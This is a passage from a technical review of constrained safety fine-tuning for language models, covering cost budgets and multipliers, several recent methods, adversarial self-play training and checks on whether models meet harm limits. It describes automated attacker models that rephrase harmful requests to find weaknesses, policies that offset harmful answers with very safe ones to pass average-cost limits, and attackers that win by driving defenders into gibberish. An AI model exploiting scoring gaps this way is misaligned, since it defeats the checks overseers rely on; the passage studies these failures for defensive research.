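The paper's main theorem is weaker than this exact result. It states that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the budget by at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. This minimum λ is too small by a factor of two. For example, let R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. Suppose the safe response has reward −1 and a cost exactly at the budget, while the harmful one has reward 1 and a cost 0.15 over it. The harmful response scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe response's −1, so the best policy always gives the harmful response and exceeds the budget by 0.15. The theorem would hold if it required λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, or if rewards were never negative.

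The paper also claims that a Lagrangian approach can't offer such a guarantee. But the same argument gives the same bound on the excess for an ordinary penalty with a fixed λ. The new penalty's advantage is instead that it doesn't sacrifice reward by pushing the policy far below the budget.

"Certifiable" is too strong for the trained models. The theorem applies to a perfectly optimised policy, and it limits the average score from a cost model, not the score of each response or the actual harm. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only in expectation, although it criticises Lagrangian methods for lacking guarantees on each response. It also uses a moderate λ, chosen without knowing R_max. With rewards of up to 10 in magnitude and a λ of 30, the corrected bound allows the average cost to exceed its limit by up to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

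During training, the penalty is on when the measured average is over budget and off otherwise, so each update includes either the full cost gradient or none of it. For the example's policy to stay at 20% with λ = 1.5, the penalty must be on for a fraction λ*/λ of updates, or about 56%. With λ = 30, it must be on for only 2.8%, and each of those updates pushes the policy much harder.

Noise then brings back some of the overshoot the method was meant to remove. If batch averages are normally distributed around the true cost, the policy will settle with its true average about 1.9 standard errors below the budget, where batch averages exceed the budget 2.8% of the time. This may partly explain why a weight of 30 cut helpfulness so sharply in the paper's test. Larger batches and a λ not far above λ* both reduce the problem.

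*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier to make fine-tuned models meet application-specific requirements. For a single budget, such a barrier adds μ · log(d − E[c]) to the objective, where μ is a small positive number. This term acts like a multiplier of μ/(d − E[c]), which rises steeply as the policy approaches the budget and never drops suddenly to zero. In the two-response example, the harmful share is about 15% with μ = 0.1 and 19.4% with μ = 0.01. Because a smaller μ lets the policy get closer to the budget, developers shrink it as training proceeds.

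The logarithm is undefined for a policy over budget, so training has to start with a policy that is within budget. A model that starts over budget, such as Alpaca-7B, would need either ordinary safety training first or a loose budget that tightens over time.

### A cost model built on labels alone

CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. It fine-tunes the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, together with a new classification layer, to predict whether a response is safe (0) or unsafe (1). This training uses no comparisons between responses. Any response that contains information useful for wrongdoing is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

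The classifier matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time and scored 0.91–0.96 on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution. It assigned a cost of 0.05 to a harmless reply about picking a lock in a novel, compared with 0.80 from the Safe RLHF cost model. For a reply that refused to help steal government data and called the idea dangerous, the classifier assigned 0.35 and the cost model 0.70. The classifier's scores are better, but a cost of 0.35 for a refusal could still put a very cautious policy over a tight budget.

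In the paper's comparisons, human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF to existing baselines about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper also reports that its method was about eight times as efficient as Safe RLHF at identifying unsafe responses. That figure comes from a dataset the CS-RLHF team built and labelled by its own rule. Safe RLHF's annotators followed a different rule, so some of the measured errors may be differences of definition.

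Dropping comparisons may also worsen results, since a plain classifier worked less well than the full cost model in *Safe RLHF*. Developers can use either the classifier or the penalty without the other. Combining the new penalty with a cost model trained on both labels and comparisons would test how much each contributes.

### Choosing λ for a frozen model

Developers can apply a multiplier without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts and finds λ with the same kind of offline calculation as MoCAN. A binary search is enough because the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the correct λ as the number of prompts and responses grows. The frozen model then uses Best-of-N, generating several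 responses to each user's request, and a reranker returns the one with the highest r − λc.

The calibrated λ does not quite solve the budget problem for Best-of-N, although the paper presents it as the solution. The calculation is for a policy that picks responses with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β), while Best-of-N always picks the response with the highest score. In the two-response example at λ = 0.85, the safe response scores higher, so Best-of-N returns a harmful one only if every sample is harmful. This happens 25% of the time with two samples, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight, while the budget allows 20%. At any λ below 0.5, the harmful response scores higher, and Best-of-N with four samples returns it 94% of the time.

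Picking one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), gives a closer match. In the example, 26% of the responses picked this way are harmful with four samples, and the share approaches 20% as N grows. Alternatively, developers can keep Best-of-N and run the binary search on the measured cost of the responses it selects. The search still works because, for a fixed set of samples, raising λ never makes the reranker choose a higher-cost response. With many varied prompts, the jumps largely average out.

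LARA can also steer generation one token at a time by adding the combined score to the log-probability of each candidate token. The paper makes weaker claims for this version. The right probability for a token depends on every way the response might continue, which is too much to compute, so the calibrated λ is only a reasonable guess.

Best-of-N gave the best results among the inference-time methods in the paper's experiments. It came close to the direct-alignment baselines, even though they fine-tune the model and best-of-N leaves it frozen. However, each request takes more compute, since a service using N = 16 has to generate 16 responses and score each with two models. Developers can change the budget within minutes. The paper also warns that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. This problem matters for every method here but is easiest to fix with best-of-N.

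### Comparing the alternatives

| Method | Training runs | Data needed | What theory guarantees | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 1 | Scored reference responses and response pairs | Meets the budget if scores are right and training reaches the ideal policy | Nothing corrects λ if training falls short |
| PeCAN | 3 | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | As for MoCAN, if log-ratios reflect people's preferences | Unreliable log-ratios |
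| Repeated steps in λ, including constrained DPO | 1 per value of λ | Scored responses from each new policy | Near the optimum, up to the parametrisation gap | Expense |
| Stepwise alignment | 2, plus 1 for each further λ | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Optimal only at the right λ | No step finds the right λ |
| Penalty on the excess | 1 | Scored responses from the current policy | Optimal for any λ of at least λ* | Abrupt updates, and overshoot when λ is large |
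| LARA | 0 | Scored reference responses | Meets the budget if the sampler matches the ideal policy | Best-of-N doesn't match it |

The run counts are for one limit and exclude the training of reward and cost models. All the head-to-head results above come from the new methods' developers, who also chose the baselines and their settings. These results are good evidence that each method works, but not that any of them is better than a well-tuned run of joint training.

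Developers who have scoring models should probably start with the offline calculation, even if they plan to train the policy and multiplier jointly. It takes little time once the responses are scored, and it shows whether the budget is plausible and roughly where λ should end up. Starting a joint run near this value avoids much of the initial swing and the slow climb from a small λ under the Safe RLHF rule. If the training loss divides by 1 + λ, the calculation should use the resulting larger KL weight, (1 + λ)β.

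## Limits stricter than an average over prompts

Suppose a policy gives ten responses, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the policy meets a budget of zero and λ falls, although one response in ten is very harmful. A limit on average cost can't prevent this, even if training enforces it perfectly. For stricter protection, developers can limit the cost of every response, require statistical confidence that the average is within budget, compare the whole spread of costs with the reference policy's, or train against a second model that is trained to find the hardest prompts.

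### How safe responses offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues call this flaw "safety compensation". It is most likely when training mixes ordinary questions with risky ones, because each very safe answer lets other answers be more harmful without pushing the average over the limit. The same λ weights harm on every prompt, so the policy learns to give harmful answers where they gain the most reward.

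The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. Its average cost started above zero on the first set, near zero on the second, and below zero on the third, even though nearly half its responses to the third set were unsafe. With a budget of zero, Safe RLHF did little on the third set, because λ increases only when the average cost exceeds the budget. Late in training, about a third of the 128 responses in a batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the researchers' own method.

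A lower budget helps, but a policy can meet it without improving the harmful responses. In the ten-response example, a policy could meet a budget of −3 by moving each of the nine safe responses from −2 to −4.5 and leaving the harmful one at +10.

### Counting only positive costs

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method Peng and colleagues propose, replaces each cost with max(c, 0). A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is. The policy maximises

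E[r] − λ · E[max(c, 0)] − β · KL,

while λ rises as long as any harm remains. In the ten-response example, the average positive cost is 1, so the policy fails a budget of zero. The penalty in CS-RLHF would miss this case, because it averages the costs first and ignores the result if it is within budget.

The average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. A budget of zero on the positive costs therefore requires every response the policy can give to have a cost of at most zero. Peng and colleagues prove that the min-max version of their objective is equivalent to this requirement.

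RePO splits each training batch into safe and unsafe responses. It updates the policy on safe responses using only their reward advantage A_r. For unsafe ones, it also uses the cost advantage A_c, through the combination (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ) that Safe RLHF applies to every response. This only approximates the objective. If an unsafe response is less harmful than the value function predicted, its cost advantage is negative, and the update can make that response more likely.

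| Starting model | Method | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise alignment | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Stepwise alignment | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

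On Alpaca-7B, RePO's average cost was −13.85, close to Safe RLHF's −12.50, but its share of unsafe responses was less than half as large. So policies with similar average costs can differ a lot in how often their responses are unsafe. RePO's reward also rose slightly instead of falling, perhaps because it doesn't penalize responses that are already safe.

The runs differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. On Alpaca-7B they used the released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own, and on Llama3.2-3B they set RePO's policy learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. GPT-4 judged 28–31% of RePO's responses unsafe, and even a policy that met the limit on every response would be safe only by the cost model's standard.

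### A multiplier that can only rise

Slater's condition fails under this stricter limit when the budget is zero, because E[max(c, 0)] is never negative and so no policy can bring it below the budget. The update adds α · E[max(c, 0)] to λ, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues therefore describe λ as a growing penalty instead of a true Lagrange multiplier.

In the earlier two-response example, with β at 0.5, the harmful response now scores 1 − λ and the safe one scores 0. The odds of the harmful response are exp(2 − 2λ), which is above zero for every finite λ. If the step size is 0.5 and the policy adapts fully before each update, λ is about 3.3 after 100 updates, when the harmful share is about 1%. After 10,000 updates, λ is about 5.6 and still rising, and the harmful share is about 0.01%.

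RePO therefore needs a cap on λ to stop it from growing too fast to control. The researchers set the cap at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO trains with a fixed weight on positive costs and is no longer equivalent to enforcing a limit on every response.

The need for a cap supports the broader objection that enforcing safety on every response makes training brittle. The penalty becomes erratic as unsafe responses become rare. If 0.5% of responses are unsafe, about half of all batches of 128 contain none, and the others contain one or two, which a large λ penalizes heavily. As λ grows, cost also comes to dominate the score of unsafe responses, with 94% of the weight at λ = 15.

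Scoring errors make this worse, because rectifying the cost stops them from cancelling. Suppose every response truly has a cost of −3, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The measured average is still −3, which satisfies an ordinary budget of zero. But 16% of the responses appear unsafe, and the average positive cost is 0.25. λ would keep rising even though every response is safe, and training would push the policy away from any answer whose cost the model tends to overestimate.

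A small positive budget avoids much of this. If the average positive cost may be at most 0.05, a policy can stay below the limit, and λ can fall again. In the two-response example, λ would settle at about 2.5 with a harmful share of 5%. Such a budget also limits severe harm, since at most 0.5% of responses could have a cost above 10. It no longer requires every response to have no positive cost, but training could not have met that requirement exactly anyway, because a language model gives almost every possible response some probability.

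### Requiring the limit to hold with high probability

Developers can only measure the average cost on a sample of prompts, so a policy that appears to be just under the limit may exceed it. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, still limits the average but controls the risk of this mistake. Developers choose a failure probability δ, such as 10%, and set aside some prompts for a safety test.

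Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit,

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.

K equals 4t/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ (about 1.28 when δ is 10%). With a batch size of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the policy has to reach an average cost of −2.5 to satisfy a budget of zero. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These factors add a margin because training checks the same data repeatedly, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

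The standard deviation also changes which responses the training targets. With K at 0.5, one more point of cost counts double for a response two standard deviations above the average cost, and not at all for a response two standard deviations below it. If a response is more than two standard deviations below the average, making it safer lowers its score because that widens the spread of costs.

After training, the policy answers the prompts that developers set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. The policy passes if

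average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √n ≤ d.

With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the added term is about 0.10. If the budget is zero, a policy with a measured average of −0.20 passes, but one with an average of −0.05 fails even though that is within budget. With 100 test prompts, the average would have to be −0.65 or lower to pass.

If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Developers can then keep the base model, collect more data or train again. Because the theorem counts returning no model as safe, it guarantees that the algorithm will rarely return an over-budget model, but not that it will return a model at all.

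The guarantee weakens when developers test more than one model. An over-budget model has up to a 10% chance of passing, so if developers train five such models and test each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can reach 41%. Testing each at a δ of 2% would keep the total risk within 10%. Reusing the same test prompts is even riskier if developers adjust the training in response to earlier failures.

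The guarantee covers the average cost-model score on new prompts from the same source. It doesn't cover individual responses, so the policy with nine costs of −2 and one of +10 could pass with enough test prompts. It also doesn't cover changes in what users ask, as the paper acknowledges. The t-test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold if there are rare, extreme costs. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption if the costs have known bounds, but it is much stricter. With 4,000 prompts and costs between −20 and 20, it adds about 0.68 to the sample average, while the t-test adds 0.10.

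To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts and a budget of zero. Every candidate passed the safety test, and every one was within budget on a large separate dataset. These results only narrowly support the guarantee, because zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% (at 95% confidence), just under the 10% the method allows. Since no candidate failed the test, the runs show that pessimistic training leaves a comfortable margin, but they don't show whether the test catches bad models.

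HC-RLHF also met all five budgets from 0 to −12 on Llama3.2-3B, including the two that Safe RLHF missed, with one run each. In a GPT judge's comparisons on 100 prompts, it beat Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with ties for the rest. The gain in helpfulness is surprising for a stricter limit, but the limit may not be the cause, because HC-RLHF used a simpler policy-gradient algorithm where Safe RLHF used PPO.

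### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole cost distribution instead of its average. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a policy's responses stay at or below, so that only the costliest tenth of responses exceed Q(0.9). The trained policy is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its Q(q) is at or below the reference policy's for every q, which covers typical responses as well as the worst ones.

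Full dominance is hard to train for, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires a minimum total improvement κ:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile where the new policy is worse. Suppose nine in ten of the reference policy's responses have cost 0 and the tenth has cost 5. A new policy lowers the cost of the nine to −12 and raises the cost of the tenth to 30. The integral is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the κ of 10 that the researchers used, even though the worst responses are now much worse. The average cost falls by only 8.3, so the policy would fail a requirement to lower it by 10. In this basic form, RAD's limit is weaker than a requirement to lower the average by κ, because any policy that meets that requirement also has improvements that add up to at least κ.

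Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee applies in full only if the reverse gaps, where the new policy is worse, shrink to zero. They expect this to happen near convergence, but the constraint does not require it.

RAD becomes stricter than an average when developers weight the quantiles. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of responses limits their average cost, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The policy in the example then fails, because its worst tenth shows no improvement. If the reverse gaps are zero, the CVaR must be at least κ lower than the reference policy's. Other weightings count higher costs more heavily without ignoring the rest. All these weightings pool the prompts, so harm could still move from one prompt to another without changing any quantile.

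During training, RAD collects costs from the current policy and the reference policy and computes their quantiles. It uses a smoothed version of the integral to calculate how much lowering each quantile would help. It then gives each response a bonus for every quantile that its cost is at or below, and multiplies the bonuses by λ. λ rises when the total improvement is less than κ and falls when it is more.

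The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three seeds for each. They set Safe RLHF's budget to −10, which matches κ because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The last column compares each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Weighting of quantiles | Safe by cost model | Wins / ties / losses |
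|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
| Quadratic | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |

The paper describes RAD as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven versions had a lower average share of safe responses. The version with equal weighting serves as a control, because its constraint is no stricter than a limit on the average and it uses the same training algorithm as the other versions. It did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the other versions' gains came from weighting the worst responses more heavily. The CVaR version shows this effect most clearly, since its worst responses were safer than Safe RLHF's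 even though its average cost was higher.

That version gained safety but scored lower on reward than Safe RLHF, while the quadratic, exponential and Wang versions roughly matched Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, most of the leads are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the evidence for any particular weighting is still weak.

### When an adversary chooses the prompts

So far the prompts have come from a fixed dataset, but users who want a harmful answer write their own and rephrase them until one works. Some researchers therefore train a second language model, the attacker, to write the prompts. This is a different min-max problem, in which the minimising side is a language model instead of a number λ.

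*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Self-RedTeam. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the exchange from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0, and a safe, useful answer above 0. The defender maximises the average score and the attacker minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own policy alone.

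Their theorem states that at such an equilibrium the defender answers *every* prompt safely, as the judge defines safety. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the score to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker.
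4. The defender could therefore do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model normally samples its answers. For a sampling defender, the same steps show only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answered some prompt usefully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time could average 0.2, and the proof wouldn't rule it out, because useful answers can still offset harmful ones to the same prompt.

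The trained system also uses rewards outside the zero-sum game. Both sides earn points for following a set format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the intent of the request it started from. Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as constraints under which the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts and the defender may not refuse benign requests. In their view, the game is still zero-sum within these constraints, and the extra rewards are soft penalties that approximate them.

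They write that the theorem carries over unchanged, but the proof no longer works as it stands because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constrained game forbids. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones safely. It is plausible that the allowed set contains such a defender, but the proof would have to assume this. The constraints may also forbid the proof's single-prompt attacker if it has to keep writing benign prompts. The penalties also have fixed weights, which don't adjust as a multiplier would.

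More importantly, an equilibrium theorem describes a point where training could stop, but doesn't show that training reaches it. Two players who keep adapting to each other can circle that point, as the policy and λ do, and neural networks may be unable to represent the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

The measured gains fall well short of what the theorem guarantees. Liu and colleagues used a single network for both roles and trained it on 26,000 harmful and benign prompts, half of which the attacker rewrote. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers to adversarially worded requests fell from 13.1% to 6.4% on HarmBench and from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, a harder set. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, the failure rate fell only from 76% to 66%. This may be partly because the training game lasts a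 single exchange.

This model remained helpful. It answered 96.9% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 99.2%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers, rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. An added imitation loss on ordinary questions was essential for preserving helpfulness. Without it, the model was safer, with 27.2% harmful answers on WildJailbreak, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 21.0%. Llama3.1-8B became somewhat less helpful even with the added loss, and its win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

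The researchers also trained the defender on fixed prompts, with the same imitation loss, to measure what the attacker contributes. That model gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play, but the two were nearly equal on another set of adversarial prompts. Self-play therefore contributes to the improvement, but ordinary safety training accounts for a good part of it.

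### Why the game need not be zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker. If the attacker gets the defender to write gibberish, the answer is neither useful nor a good way to handle a harmful request, so the defender loses and the attacker wins. The attacker can therefore win without finding realistic weaknesses, and the defender doesn't learn to resist attacks that exploit them.

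In their game, AdvGame, each side has its own aim. The defender should help with benign requests and steer harmful ones toward safe, related information. The attacker succeeds if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and it gets no reward for gibberish. The two are separate networks, because a model trained to write harmful prompts is unsafe to deploy. A judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, which the researchers consider harder to exploit.

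AdvGame also has an equilibrium result. With a KL penalty for each side and unrestricted policies, each side has a single best policy, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. This result does not establish how safe the defender is at that equilibrium, and the KL penalty keeps harmful answers possible.

By the same argument, the defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, provided the prompt makes clear whether the request is harmful. An ideal defender would therefore end up the same whichever attacker it faced, as long as every prompt came up sometimes. The case for training an attacker is practical, because a real model is trained on only a few of the possible prompts and the attacker concentrates those where the defender is weak.

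Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o to judge harmful answers. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult general requests.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| After Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
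| After AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| After Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| After AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame was much safer on both benchmarks, and its general answers improved. It also held up better against most automated attacks that adapt to the model under test. On Qwen2.5-7B, three such attacks succeeded 45–62% of the time before training and 7–25% afterwards. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama3.1-8B deserve some caution because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves. Liu and colleagues report that the model from their own run answered 93.6% of benign prompts, though they used a different judge.

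It is less clear that the form of the game caused the improvement. Keeping the attacker fixed, so that it learned only the required format, raised the rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs raised the WildJailbreak rate to 30.8%, and generating the training examples with the current networks instead of a moving average of their recent weights raised it to 49.5%. The adaptive attacker helped, but pairwise scoring and weight averaging mattered more on WildJailbreak. Averaging the weights plausibly damps the same kind of oscillation that occurs in the policy and λ.

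The version of AdvGame trained with GRPO on individual scores is the closest comparison to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate networks and non-zero-sum reward. It gave harmful answers 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, and 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1%. These results favour AdvGame's design, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of separate networks.

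On Llama3.1-8B, AdvGame left the model refusing or deflecting about 30% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, up from about 1%. Neither game sets a limit on harm or needless refusals, so training has no signal that the defender has become cautious enough. Developers could cap refusals of the attacker's benign prompts and let a multiplier set the penalty for refusing, as Han did with a fixed set of prompts. However, the attacker would keep changing the prompts while the multiplier adjusted, so training would have to keep the multiplier stable as well as the attacker and defender.

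## Checking whether a trained model keeps to its limit

A trained model may stay within budget according to the cost model used in its training and still give too many harmful answers in use. Before accepting it, developers should check the final checkpoint (the weights saved at the end of training), test it on new prompts with a different judge, repeat the training with other random seeds and have people read a sample of responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score isn't enough, and calls for held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

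### The final cost and multiplier

The first step is to average the costs of fresh responses from the final checkpoint, since the moving average in the training logs lags behind.

The next check is whether λ has settled. In a settled run, λ is either steady with the cost at the budget, or zero with the cost at or below it. If λ is still rising, the measured cost is over budget and training stopped too early. If λ is still falling, the policy is under budget, but its cost may be oscillating and could go back over.

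Han gives an example of stopping training too early. With a 5% limit on harmful responses, λ had reached about 3.8 after 80 steps and was still rising, and the scorer measured 9% harm. On new prompts, the model's harm rate was 6.5%, lower than the 7.6% of a model trained with a 10% limit but still above its own limit. λ settled in a run of 120 steps.

A model that meets its budget under one sampling setting may exceed it under another. *Safe RLHF* trained at a temperature of 1.2, which makes responses more varied, but scored the finished models on greedy responses, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. When Han sampled three responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, 10.3% of attacks drew at least one harmful response from the calibrated model, compared with 4.8–6.1% for a single greedy response, depending on how training scaled the advantages. Because users can ask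 again, the test should use the deployed settings and allow several attempts.

### New prompts and a separate judge

Test prompts must not be used for training, calibration or choosing a checkpoint. Han also removed training prompts that shared an underlying harmful question with a test prompt, since a reworded duplicate makes the test too easy. The test set must include both harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect harm score.

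The judge should be a model that was not used to compute the reward or the cost, because the policy has already been trained to score well on the models that were. Even then, the verdict can depend on the judge. The table gives the share of harmful responses in Han's runs according to a judge given only the text, a judge also given the image, and a human annotator whose labels Han extrapolated to each model.

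| Scorer and limit on harm | Text judge | Image-reading judge | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, no limit | 12.2% | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Jev, 10% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| Jev, 5% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Open 4B scorer, 10%, uncalibrated | 12.7% | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Open 4B scorer, 10%, calibrated | 7.1% | 12.6% | 8.2% |

All three show that the Jev budgets and the calibrated budget reduced harm, but they differ on whether any model meets a 10% limit. The annotator confirmed only 54% of the stricter judge's harmful labels, compared with 81% of the text judge's, so the stricter judge isn't the better one here. Developers should choose the judge and its instructions before they see any results, or they will be tempted to keep the judge that passes the model.

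Missing labels can also hide harm. A content filter at the judge's provider blocked 11 or 12 responses per model, and these could have been among the worst. Han counted them all as harmful for the calibrated model and all as safe for the uncalibrated one, which did not change the outcome of the comparisons. Counting blocked responses as harmful is the safer choice when deciding whether to accept a model, and here it would add about one percentage point to the measured harm rate.

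### How many prompts are enough

If a model's true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate when a test finds no harmful responses, which is roughly 3/n. This bound is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. Supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 prompts with no harmful responses.

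When a test finds harm, the standard error of the harm rate p̂ measured on n prompts is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For a measured rate of 5% on 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the 95% margin is about ±4 points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin falls to ±1.4 points. The formula is rough when there are few failures. For 5 failures in 100 prompts, an exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%.

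Suppose the limit is 5% and developers want 95% confidence that the model's rate of harmful responses is below it. They can accept at most 1 harmful response in 100 prompts, or at most 38 in 1,000. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass the larger test about 94% of the time and the smaller one about 19% of the time. The smaller test would usually reject this model even though it meets the limit, which tempts developers to loosen the rule until it also passes models that exceed the limit. The safety test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same reasoning to the average cost.

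These figures assume that the judge is perfect and the prompts are independent. If the judge catches only 72% of harmful responses, as the text judge did in Han's audit, a test that finds no harmful responses to 1,000 prompts bounds the true rate at 0.42% instead of 0.3%. A thousand variations on twenty templates, or ten responses to each of a hundred prompts, provide much less evidence than a thousand separate prompts. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of requests that the test left out, however large the sample.

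### Repeating the run

Changing the random seed changes the order of prompts and the sampled responses, and sometimes the outcome. With Jev as the scorer, Han's 10% budget reduced harm on new prompts from 12.2% to 7.6% with one seed, from 10.8% to 5.1% with another, and from 10.0% to 9.8% with the third. The average reduction was 3.5 points, but the third run's was only 0.2 points. In that run, the scorer measured less harm early on, so λ rose less.

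Training with several random seeds shows whether the training method is reliable, but developers still need to test the checkpoint they choose to find out whether it is safe. If they pick the best of three runs by test score, they need to measure it again on new prompts, because part of its lead is probably luck.

Developers should compare a constrained model with a baseline by giving both the same prompts and counting those where only one model responds harmfully. In the first of those runs, the model trained with the budget avoided 59 of the baseline's harmful responses but gave 12 that the baseline did not. If the two models were equally safe, these 71 differences should split about evenly, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in ten million. The rate of harmful responses fell by 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Treating the two sets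 of answers as unrelated samples would widen that margin to about 2.6 points.

### A human audit

Auditors should label responses without knowing how the judge labeled them or which model wrote them. A random sample is inefficient, because 200 responses from a model with a 5% harm rate would contain only about ten harmful ones. Auditors should instead oversample the responses that the judge flagged, then weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their true shares of all responses.

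Han checked the text judge against one annotator on 200 responses. The judge had labelled 9.9% of all responses harmful. The annotator agreed with 81% of those labels, and the judge had flagged 72% of the responses the annotator considered harmful. The human rate is therefore about 9.9% × 0.81 / 0.72, or 11.1%, which matches the reported 11.2% apart from rounding. The judge's rate was a little over one percentage point too low, which could determine whether a model near its limit is found to meet it.

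One annotator's labels also reflect one person's standards. Having two or three people label the same part of the sample would show how much the result depends on the annotator.

### When the learned cost stops tracking harm

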